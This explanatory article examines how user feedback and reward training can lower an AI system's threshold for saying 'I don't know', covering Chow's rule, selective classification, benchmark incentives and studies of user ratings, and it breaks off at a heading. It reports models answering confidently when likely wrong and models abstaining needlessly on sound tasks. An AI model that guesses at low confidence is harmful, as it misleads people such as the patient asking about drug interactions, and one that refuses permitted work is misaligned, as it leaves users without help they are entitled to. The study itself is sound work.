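# How user feedback can lower an AI system's threshold for saying "I don't know"

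## What an abstention threshold is and how it can move

An AI system that answers questions can also decline to answer, usually with some version of "I don't know". Its abstention threshold is the minimum probability of being right at which it will answer. Developers adjust many such systems using feedback from users, who often prefer a plausible answer to an admission of ignorance, so the threshold may fall without anyone choosing to lower it.

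Suppose a patient asks an assistant whether she can take a new antibiotic with the blood thinner she already uses. The assistant's candidate answer, "yes, that is safe", has a 60% chance of being right. The assistant gives this answer if its threshold is 50%, but if its threshold is 75%, it says that it does not know and sends her to a pharmacist. The better threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and the next section works through that calculation.

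Real systems handle such questions very differently. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) describes MIND, a psychiatry model that generally could not answer questions about drug interactions. Its developers thought this appropriate because most such questions depend on the particular patient and should go to a clinician. Other models answer regardless. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tested three models on invented drug names and found that 66–98% of the responses that treated the drug as real expressed no uncertainty.

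### The terms, on ten questions

Abstention means declining to answer because the system may not know the answer. A safety refusal means declining because the request looks harmful or improper, and it can happen even when the system is certain of the answer. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" for both, and also for declining because the question has no answer. This wider usage is unhelpful for discussing thresholds, because a cut-off on the probability of being right governs abstention in the narrower sense but has no bearing on whether someone should get instructions for a poison.

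The table shows ten invented questions, the system's confidence in its best answer to each, and whether that answer is right. Question 7 is the patient's.

| Question | Confidence | Best answer | Threshold 75% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | right | answers | answers |
| 2 | 95% | right | answers | answers |
| 3 | 90% | right | answers | answers |
| 4 | 85% | right | answers | answers |
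| 5 | 80% | wrong | answers | answers |
| 6 | 70% | right | abstains | answers |
| 7 | 60% | wrong | abstains | answers |
| 8 | 60% | right | abstains | answers |
| 9 | 40% | right | abstains | abstains |
| 10 | 25% | wrong | abstains | abstains |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, which is 50% at the higher threshold and 80% at the lower. Selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answers. At the higher threshold, one of five answers is wrong (20%), and at the lower, two of eight are wrong (25%). A system that answered everything would get three of ten wrong. But at the higher threshold, the system also withholds correct answers to questions 6, 8 and 9.

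Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured the same trade-off on a real model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, and it got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When they added an option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Coverage therefore fell from 100% to about 43%, while selective risk fell only from 36% to 31%.

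All of this assumes that the system is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 60% of the answers it gives at 60% confidence are right. The ten confidences above add up to seven expected right answers, and seven are right. That is encouraging, but ten answers are far too few to establish calibration. Language models' raw confidence figures often need correcting. GPT-4o's were so extreme that Kumaran and colleagues had to divide the underlying scores by 4.1 before converting them to probabilities. After that correction, confidence and accuracy differed by 4.6 percentage points on average.

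### Where a threshold can sit

An abstention threshold is most visible when it is a rule outside the model, where ordinary software compares a confidence score with a number. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot worked this way in 2022, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). A small statistical model scored each possible suggestion from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. The score probably estimated the chance that the programmer would accept the suggestion, which is not quite the chance that the suggestion was right. Anyone with access to the code can read a threshold like this, change it, and record the change.

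An external rule depends on accurate scores, though. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, built such a rule for 12 versions of small open models. Each model judged whether its own answer was correct, and Moon converted that judgement into a probability using questions with known answers. Coverage then fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about more obscure subjects, the rule, still set at 75%, let through so many wrong answers that never answering would have scored better. Retraining would presumably cause the same problem if it shifted a model's scores.

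A developer can instead write the threshold into the prompt, telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, but this has a much weaker effect. In Moon's tests on small models, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, even when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. Larger models follow the stated number better, but only loosely. GPT-4o abstained more as Kumaran and colleagues raised the stated threshold, but by their fitted curve, a stated threshold of 46% was enough to make it as likely to abstain as to answer when it was 80% confident. The same prompt barely worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, and the team had to try 20 paraphrases to find a good one.

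The third location is the trained weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Here the threshold is a tendency in the model's behavior that no line of code or text contains, so researchers can only infer it by experiment. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o prompts that named no threshold and plotted how often it abstained against its confidence. It abstained half the time at about 77% confidence, and abstention fell gradually as confidence rose. On a question like the patient's, at 60% confidence, the fitted curve gives abstention roughly seven times in ten.

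Even a developer who aims for a particular threshold does not end up with a number inside the model. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Tab feature with a reward that encourages suggestions programmers accept and discourages those they reject. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor explain the idea with a simplified example, in which the model should show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. At an acceptance chance of *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. They left it to the training process whether the model represents the chance of acceptance anywhere.

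These locations overlap in practice. The 77% for GPT-4o came from a prompt that told the model it was "better to be safe than sorry", and a different sentence might well have changed the figure. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a text was AI-written, and telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, moved their cut-off in 48 of 72 comparisons. A measured threshold therefore describes a model together with its prompt. Anyone who sets a threshold in the prompt or an external rule still has to consider how training changes the weights.

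### How feedback changes a deployed model

Training on feedback begins with people rating a single response, such as with a thumbs up or down, or comparing two responses to the same request and picking the better one. These judgments can't steer training directly, because training requires scores for millions of responses that no person has seen. So developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people will like.

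*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes the whole process at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can put a heart on a response, which they do about once in a thousand messages. The team trained a reward model on a million responses, with and without hearts, to predict the chance that a response would get one. Two other reward models, trained on the judgements of paid annotators, scored helpfulness and safety.

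In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a request, the reward models score them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the scores come from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward models give "I don't know" a low score, the model will tend to produce it less often after training, even if nobody writes a rule about abstention.

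The developer then tests the new version on fixed sets of questions and in an A/B test, which shows it to some users while others keep the old one. In Meta's A/B test, the version trained most heavily on hearts received 28% more of them, though its helpfulness and safety scores had slipped beforehand. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with actual changes in hearts across ten earlier versions. They proposed using these scores, alongside checks on factuality and safety, to block releases that users would like less. This is sensible engineering, but any dislike of "I don't know" reflected in the hearts would influence both the model's training and the decision to release it.

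The last step is release, and then the cycle starts again. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar sequence for ChatGPT, in which the company often tests many small changes separately and then merges them into one update. The cycle can be much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor collects reactions to its coding model Composer, adjusts the weights, checks for regressions and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

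### A hypothesis in four parts

The worry about user feedback and "I don't know" is a chain of four claims, and each can fail separately.

1. **Feedback penalises abstention.** People rate "I don't know" below a plausible answer to the same question, including answers that are wrong. One can test this by collecting ratings of both.
2. **Training on that feedback lowers abstention.** A model should abstain less on a fixed set of questions after training than an otherwise identical model that trained without the signal.
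3. **The fall comes in small steps.** Across a series of releases, abstention should slide gradually, without one conspicuous drop.
4. **Each step passes review.** The tests before each release should come out acceptable, even though people comparing the last version with the first might object.

Feedback pushes a model towards answering only if abstaining earns a lower reward than the answer the model would otherwise have given. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users rarely put a heart on a response that turns them away. But these were mostly safety refusals, and people may feel differently about an honest "I don't know". At Cursor, feedback had the opposite effect. The Tab model's reward discouraged suggestions that programmers did not accept, and the newly trained version made 21% fewer suggestions. Cursor's Composer began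 asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward never penalized it for code it had not written. Cursor had to change the reward to stop the number of edits from collapsing.

The ten questions show how the third and fourth claims could both be true. Lowering the threshold from 75% to 65% changes only question 6, which the system now answers correctly. Coverage rises to 60% and selective risk falls from 20% to 17%, so a reviewer would readily approve the change. Lowering the threshold again to 55% makes the system answer questions 7 and 8 as well, one of them wrongly, and selective risk rises to 25%. Real tests use many more questions, so luck plays a smaller part, but a small step still affects only the questions whose confidence lies between the old threshold and the new one. OpenAI has described a similar failure in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined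 changes that had each looked beneficial, though the problem there was flattery and not a loss of abstention.

### Improvement and erosion

A fall in abstention may be what a developer should want. The assistant may have learned more about antibiotics, so that its answer to the patient is now 90% likely to be right. It can then answer under the old threshold of 75% without any added risk. Or the old threshold may have been too cautious, and the developer weighed the consequences and lowered it on purpose. The threshold has eroded if the assistant gives an answer that is still only 60% likely to be right and nobody decided that a 40% chance of error was acceptable. In all three cases, the patient just sees an answer.

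A model can be too cautious. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks. Each pair had one task that the model should carry out and a near-copy with a single flaw that should make it stop. A strict instruction to stop when in doubt helped two models that had been acting too readily. But with the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.7, which was already well balanced, needlessly abstained on 41% of the sound tasks, up from 19%.

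Training can also lower the effective threshold by making a model more overconfident. In all four model families that Moon compared, the versions trained on preference comparisons were more overconfident on multiple-choice questions than the versions just before them, by about nine percentage points on average, with almost no change in accuracy. Suppose an external rule requires 75% confidence, and training raises the system's confidence in its answer to the patient from 60% to 80% without making the answer more likely to be right. The answer now passes, so the threshold has dropped in terms of the actual probability of being right, even though the rule still requires 75% confidence.

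Telling these cases apart requires measuring two things that an abstention rate combines. Signal-detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements, calls them sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well a system separates the cases where it should go ahead from those where it should not, and the criterion is how much evidence it needs before going ahead. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained four models that had to choose whether to take an action, and shifted their criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose in the models that had started out too cautious and fell in those that had been too ready to act.

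Liu and colleagues applied the same analysis to successive releases. Between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sensitivity rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the criterion shifted towards acting, so the newer model was better at telling when to act and also more inclined to act. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, sensitivity hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), but the criterion shifted clearly towards acting. Liu and colleagues note that training which rewards action would produce this pattern. Their tasks include dangerous or contradictory instructions as well as gaps in knowledge, so the figures only partly measure abstention. They also don't show whether anyone at DeepSeek intended the shift. If it was intended, it was a policy that people can argue with; otherwise it was threshold drift, a change in the effective threshold over time that no one decided on.

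## Setting the threshold from the cost of errors

An abstention threshold follows from the values assigned to a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Choosing those values is the hard part, since calculating the threshold from them takes only a few lines of algebra. The calculation is known as Chow's rule, after Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gave the best rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems.

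### Chow's rule

Let *R* be the value of a right answer, *W* the value of a wrong one and *A* the value of abstaining. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average. Abstaining is worth *A* either way. So the system should answer when

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*W* > *A*.

Moving the terms without *p* to the right gives *p*(*R* − *W*) > *A* − *W*. A right answer is worth more than a wrong one, so one can divide by *R* − *W*:

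*p* > (*A* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. It stays the same for every question on which the three values are the same.

In the first example, a trivia assistant scores 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and loses 0.5 for a wrong answer because it spoils the game a little. The threshold for answering is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the assistant should give it.

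For the patient who asks whether she can combine an antibiotic with her blood thinner, a right answer saves a call to the pharmacist, which is worth 1. If the assistant abstains, she makes the call, which is worth 0. A wrong "yes" could cause a serious bleed, which someone might value at −9. With these values, the threshold is 9/10, or 90%, and the 60% answer is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3. Even 75%, the stricter of the two thresholds in the earlier example, would be too low.

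The value of abstaining needs as much thought as the cost of an error. If the pharmacy is closed until Monday and the patient will skip her antibiotic in the meantime, abstaining might be worth −2, and the threshold falls to 70%. An "I don't know" that sends her to an open pharmacy is worth more than one that leaves her with no help, so it justifies a higher threshold.

The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold *t* implies that a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a right answer is good, measuring both from abstention. The ratio is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. A system whose threshold slips from 75% to 50% therefore behaves as if errors had become a third as bad relative to the benefit of right answers, and a reviewer can ask whether anyone believes they have.

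Using a single *W* is a simplification because it treats all errors alike. Wrongly telling the patient that the drugs are safe could injure her, while wrongly telling her that they are unsafe might only delay treatment. If those errors have values of −9 and −1, "yes" needs 90% confidence and "no" only 50%. Another simplification, as Dalitz points out in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, is Chow's assumption that the probabilities are known. If a system reports 90% confidence for answers that are right 70% of the time, the rule will let through answers that it should stop.

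### Choosing an error rate instead

Many people would rather not assign a numerical cost to a harm such as a bleed. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of a self-driving system that can hand control back to a human, where sensible costs for errors and handovers are hard to work out. They instead propose choosing an acceptable error rate among the answers and letting the system answer as often as it can within that limit. This approach belongs to a line of work that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named selective classification in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

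Its main tool is the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. The ten invented questions from the previous section give a rough one. If the system answers only the four questions it is most confident about, its selective risk is zero. The risk is 20% at 50% coverage, 17% at 60%, 25% at 80%, and 30% when the system answers everything. With thousands of questions, the curve would be much smoother. A confidence score that carried no information would give a roughly flat line at 30%, because the system would be no more accurate on the questions it answered than on the rest.

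Feedback can lower a system's threshold, which moves it along its curve towards more answers and usually more errors. It can also lower the curve itself, by helping the system learn more or get better at telling good answers from bad.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two common ways to set the threshold. A developer can fix the highest tolerable selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the lowest tolerable coverage and minimize risk. The second option suits a help desk that can pass only a tenth of its questions to staff, but the system must then answer 90% of questions even in a week when they are unusually hard.

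Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to meet a risk target with a guarantee. Their method needs a trained classifier, a confidence score and a sample of labeled examples. It tries a cut-off, counts the errors among the examples that score above it, and uses that count to calculate a plausible upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a lower cut-off, and otherwise a higher one, halving the search range each time. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the images. For a target of 1%, the method produced a classifier that answered 79% of new images and got 0.9% of those wrong. The guarantee allowed a 0.1% chance of missing the target.

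The guarantee is strong, but it assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as the labeled sample. That assumption can fail if users learn that an assistant is good at drug questions, because they may start asking harder ones. The guarantee also applies to one fixed classifier, so a developer who retrains the system on new feedback has to run the procedure again. It covers only the average over all answers, so a 1% error rate overall is compatible with a 20% error rate on drug interactions if few people ask about them. El-Yaniv and Wiener made a stronger assumption for their theory, that the data contain no noise, which hardly fits questions typed by the public.

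Another problem with choosing an error rate is that selective risk is an average, while the threshold limits how uncertain any single answer can be. On the ten questions, a threshold of 75% gives an expected selective risk of 11%, going by the stated confidences. Suppose users ask ten more questions, all easy, which the system answers with 99% confidence. The same 11% target then allows a threshold of 50%, because the expected risk over the 18 answers the system would give is only 9.7%. The system would now give the patient its 60% answer because other people asked easy questions, and a dashboard that tracked only the error rate would show an improvement.

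### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Developers usually compare language models by accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Accuracy gives a right answer 1 and everything else 0, so *A* and *W* are equal and Chow's threshold is zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that guessing is always a better strategy than saying "I don't know" under any grading that marks each reply as simply right or wrong. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one of them has some chance of being right, while "I don't know" has none.

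"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies out of 10. Its instructions would probably give "I don't know" a 3 or 4, because it doesn't help the user, and a fair reply with factual errors a 5 or 6. These benchmarks matter even if nobody trains on them, because developers use the scores to choose between data, methods and finished models.

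OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models. The first three columns below are OpenAI's figures, and the other three show points per 100 questions.

| System | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
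| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| Always "I don't know" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The older o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it scores 47 points lower if each wrong answer loses one point. It gives two extra right answers for every 49 extra wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points. Preferring o4-mini on these questions therefore means treating errors as almost harmless. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer, and a system that always abstained would have beaten it at a penalty of one point per error.

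Two models can differ in knowledge as well as in caution, so the table alone does not show which difference accounts for the newer model's two-point deficit. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, then repeated it with an added instruction to guess because only right answers would count. In the first run, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, against 20.6% for o4-mini. With the instruction, it abstained on only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first run had come from its caution. Its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56, which means that roughly one in ten of the answers it had been withholding was right.

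That added line is a simple case of what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, a question that comes with its own scoring rule. In the general version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when *p* is above *t*. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives a more familiar scheme that rewards the same behavior, in which a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*).

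They also tested how the choice of score affects a developer's decision to adopt a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On SimpleQA, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who went by accuracy would drop it. Under an open rubric that deducts one point for each error, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models tested, from Google, xAI and Anthropic, showed the same pattern. Developers who prefer accuracy can therefore remove abstention from a system through ordinary product decisions, before any user has rated a reply.

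Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics are limited because real users rarely state a threshold. The right threshold also varies, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. For a deployed assistant, either the developer must supply the threshold or the model must be able to estimate how harmful an error would be.

### Whether models obey a stated threshold

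A developer who has worked out a threshold could put it in the prompt. The four models in the open-rubric test abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they still answered far too often. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, got an even weaker response from 11 leading models. They told the models how many points a wrong answer would lose, from 1 to 100, and asked them to maximize their expected score on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. A penalty of 100 corresponds to a threshold of 99%. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, whatever the penalty, and got more than 10% wrong. The response might be weaker than in the open-rubric test because this test used problems that models mostly get right,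 where they may be poor at telling which of their answers are wrong, and because the models had to convert the penalty into a threshold themselves.

The most detailed study, by Moon, covers 12 small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, made up of four openly published systems at three stages of training each. Moon separately tests three requirements for obeying a threshold. "I don't know" must be an available reply, the model must compare a probability with the threshold, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability.

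Explicitly offering the option to abstain greatly increases abstention. At a stated threshold of 75%, the line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. In a prompt with no scoring rule, the same line raised it from 4% to 54%. Other changes of wording also mattered, as two paraphrases of the same 75% rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

The number itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line in place and by 5.5 points without it. The 93% abstention at the lower threshold may have left little room for a rise, but four other models that Moon tested had more room, abstaining on only 38–66% of questions with the line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

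Individual decisions were also inconsistent. The small models abstained at one threshold and answered at a stricter one, or switched back and forth, on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%. A model with a fixed estimate of its chances could not do this if it were following the rule. Moon then showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was right so that the model didn't need to estimate it, and asked whether to give the answer. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means strictly following the rule.

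The models' judgments of their own answers were useful, though. At a threshold of 50%, Moon's external rule, which relied on those judgments, answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the same models answered only 7% of the questions. A high abstention rate can therefore come from a model that doesn't follow the threshold and withholds many answers it should give.

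At a threshold of 50%, the external rule scored clearly higher than the "I abstain" prompt for all 12 models. At 75%, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison also favored the rule, because the judgments were converted into probabilities using labels from the same questions. When the conversion was fitted on general trivia and applied to more obscure subjects, the rule answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than never answering. When the conversion was carried over in the other direction, the rule was too cautious but still beat the prompt at 50%. A developer who can't get labels from real traffic should therefore fit the conversion on questions that are harder than the ones users ask.

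For one model, OLMo 3 7B, 200 labeled questions were enough for the external rule to beat constant abstention at 75%. 100 were too few, and using all 2,540 added little. Using the model's raw self-assessment without the conversion gave a terrible score. These results all come from short factual questions and small open models, so the numbers won't carry over to a leading commercial assistant. The distinction between the three requirements still applies, as does the warning against reading a high abstention rate as obedience.

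### Training with a price on errors

If prompts work poorly, a developer can put the three values into the reward during training. This requires questions with known answers, because the training program has to check whether each answer is right.

Wei, Yang and colleagues did this in *TruthRL* (2025) with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on factual questions accompanied by retrieved documents. The usual reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention. Their training method compares several replies to the same question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If every reply in a group is either wrong or "I don't know", the usual reward scores them all the same, and the model learns nothing from the group. If one reply is right, the model learns to avoid wrong answers and "I don't know" equally, so abstention disappears. Giving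 abstention a score of 0 fixes this, because "I don't know" then scores higher than a wrong answer but lower than a right one.

They also tried other scores for abstention. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one scores −1, Chow's rule gives the threshold implied by each abstention score.

| Score for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
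| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rises with the implied threshold, as it should. From the first row to the third, right answers fall by less than 4 percentage points and wrong answers fall by 20. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they subtract one point for a wrong answer, and a reward of 0 suits that penalty. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model in the last row scores higher, with 3 points per 100 questions against −2. The choice of reward depends on how much harm errors do where people will use the model.

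Mohamadi and colleagues keep the score for abstaining at 0 and vary the penalty for errors instead, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small model on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With no penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, which implies a threshold of 95%, it learned to abstain on everything. On competition mathematics, a larger model trained with no penalty got 11.4% of the problems wrong. With a penalty of 10, it got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34%.

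With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but on only 10% by step 300. The reward stayed the same throughout, so a sharp fall in abstention between two versions of a model can mean that it has learned which problems it can solve. The error rate among its answers would help distinguish this from a loss of caution.

Each of these models has one threshold built in. Training one model that takes the penalty from the prompt would be more convenient, and Mohamadi and colleagues tried that too. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. Moon had similar trouble when training OLMo 3 7B on stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 17% of the questions at a 30% threshold, which was not used in training, and 31% at the stricter 50%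 threshold. Training on four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order, but putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the answer rate at the 75% threshold from about 5% to 93%.

### Choosing where to put the threshold

The three locations differ in how well they control abstention and in what they leave for someone else to check.

| Location | A reviewer can read | A reviewer has to measure |
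|---|---|---|
| Rule outside the model | The threshold, its past values and the score of each withheld answer | Whether a score of 75% still means right 75% of the time |
| Prompt | The wording and its past versions | Whether abstention responds to the number at all |
| Trained weights | The values in the reward, if the developer wrote them down | The threshold itself, by testing each version |

Where a usable confidence score exists, the external rule is the best place for the threshold. The rule can only withhold answers, so the system abstains whenever either the model or the rule does. This also helps when a system learns from feedback, because if retraining makes the model answer more often, the rule still withholds low-confidence answers, as long as the developer recalibrates the scores with each version. The rule requires a few hundred labeled questions from real use, renewed as the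 questions change, and often a second query to the model for every answer. It is also harder to apply to long replies, where one paragraph can contain a dozen claims with different chances of being right.

A prompt is better for allowing a model to abstain than for setting the threshold at which it does. Telling the model that it may say "I don't know" is easy and effective, but the developer then has to measure the resulting threshold, and measure it again after any other change to the prompt.

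A threshold learned in training works without extra software, and if the reward includes a numerical penalty for errors, people can discuss that number. When the penalty changes from −3 to −1, for example, a reviewer can work out that the intended threshold has dropped from 75% to 50%. User ratings also imply a threshold, because they assign some value to right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", but those values aren't stated, so someone has to estimate them from what users do.

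## Measuring how users rate "I don't know"

To estimate the values behind user feedback, a developer needs ratings of right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", preferably for the same questions. If right and wrong answers are grouped together, "I don't know" could get poor ratings even from people who would always choose it over an error, because almost everyone would rather have a right answer than none. Someone has to check which answers were wrong, and most feedback data don't include that check.

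### Votes in Chatbot Arena

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see replies from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from conversations with a single request, so each vote concerned just one pair of replies. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand to train a classifier that sorts replies into five kinds. The classifier was right on 88% of the labeled replies held back for testing.

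| Kind of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer that admits a limitation | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The fourth row is the closest to abstention. Weaker models may abstain more and lose more for other reasons, but the penalty remained after Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their replies. With those adjustments, a refusal for lack of ability or information was 21 percentage points less likely to win than an ordinary answer, and an ethical refusal was 37 points less likely. Replies that admitted a limitation but still attempted an answer did much better than either kind of refusal, so voters seem to object mainly to getting no answer.

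These votes come closest to directly measuring how people rate abstention in everyday use, because the voters asked their own questions and also saw another model's reply. But the fourth row includes replies such as "I do not have access to real time data" to a question about the price of gold. A model could give that reply because it lacks a tool, without being uncertain about anything it had learned.

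A bigger problem is that nobody checked whether the other model's answer was right. When the other reply was an ordinary answer, the refusals in the fourth row won 13% of the votes. That could happen even if voters always preferred "I don't know" to an error they noticed. For example, abstention would win exactly 13% if the ordinary answer was wrong in 26% of these cases, voters noticed half of the errors, and they preferred the answer whenever they didn't notice one. The Arena votes therefore show that abstaining loses to ordinary answers, but not that people prefer a wrong answer to "I don't know".

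### Abstention against a wrong answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested that comparison directly in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and asked them to rate their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Some replies were right, and others were wrong answers that the researchers generated with language models and then checked. The rest were the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question", with or without a reason. This sentence appeared two or four times among the 18 replies, except in one group, which saw no abstentions.

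People were most satisfied with right answers, then with wrong answers, and least with abstentions. The reported averages work out to about 3.8 for a right answer and 3.0 for a wrong one, while an unexplained abstention got 1.2. Participants rated wrong answers about 0.8 points lower for accuracy, so they had some sense of which ones were wrong, but they still found them more satisfying than no answer. With these ratings, Chow's rule gives a threshold below zero because abstaining is worth less than being wrong, so a system that maximized satisfaction would answer every question.

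Giving a reason helped when abstentions were rare. Explaining that the system had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 among people who saw two abstentions. Among those who saw four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Without a reason, users can't tell whether the system lacks knowledge or is following a safety rule, so 1.91 is probably the fairer estimate for an honest "I don't know". It is still about a point below the rating for a wrong answer.

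Yet the participants didn't hold the abstentions against the system as a whole. At the end of the session they rated it on 13 measures, including competence, trustworthiness and whether they would use it again, and the five groups did not differ significantly. A developer who looks at ratings of single replies could conclude that users want fewer abstentions, while a survey about the same product would not show this. People with a strong need for definite answers, however, rated the system that never abstained about 0.4 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

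Participants had no use for the answers, so a mistake didn't harm them. Someone about to combine two drugs may feel differently about a wrong answer, but only if she finds out it was wrong.

Not all preference data contain a penalty for abstaining. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusals did little to distinguish the replies people chose from those they rejected, possibly because such data include harmful requests. A refusal may be the better reply to those requests, which could offset a dislike of abstention elsewhere. Developers should therefore check the data they will use for training. These data often contain enough relevant comparisons for such a check. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which describes a toolkit for analyzing preference data, reports that acknowledging limitations or uncertainty was a relevant difference in 14–36% of comparisons across three datasets.

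### Reward models and AI judges

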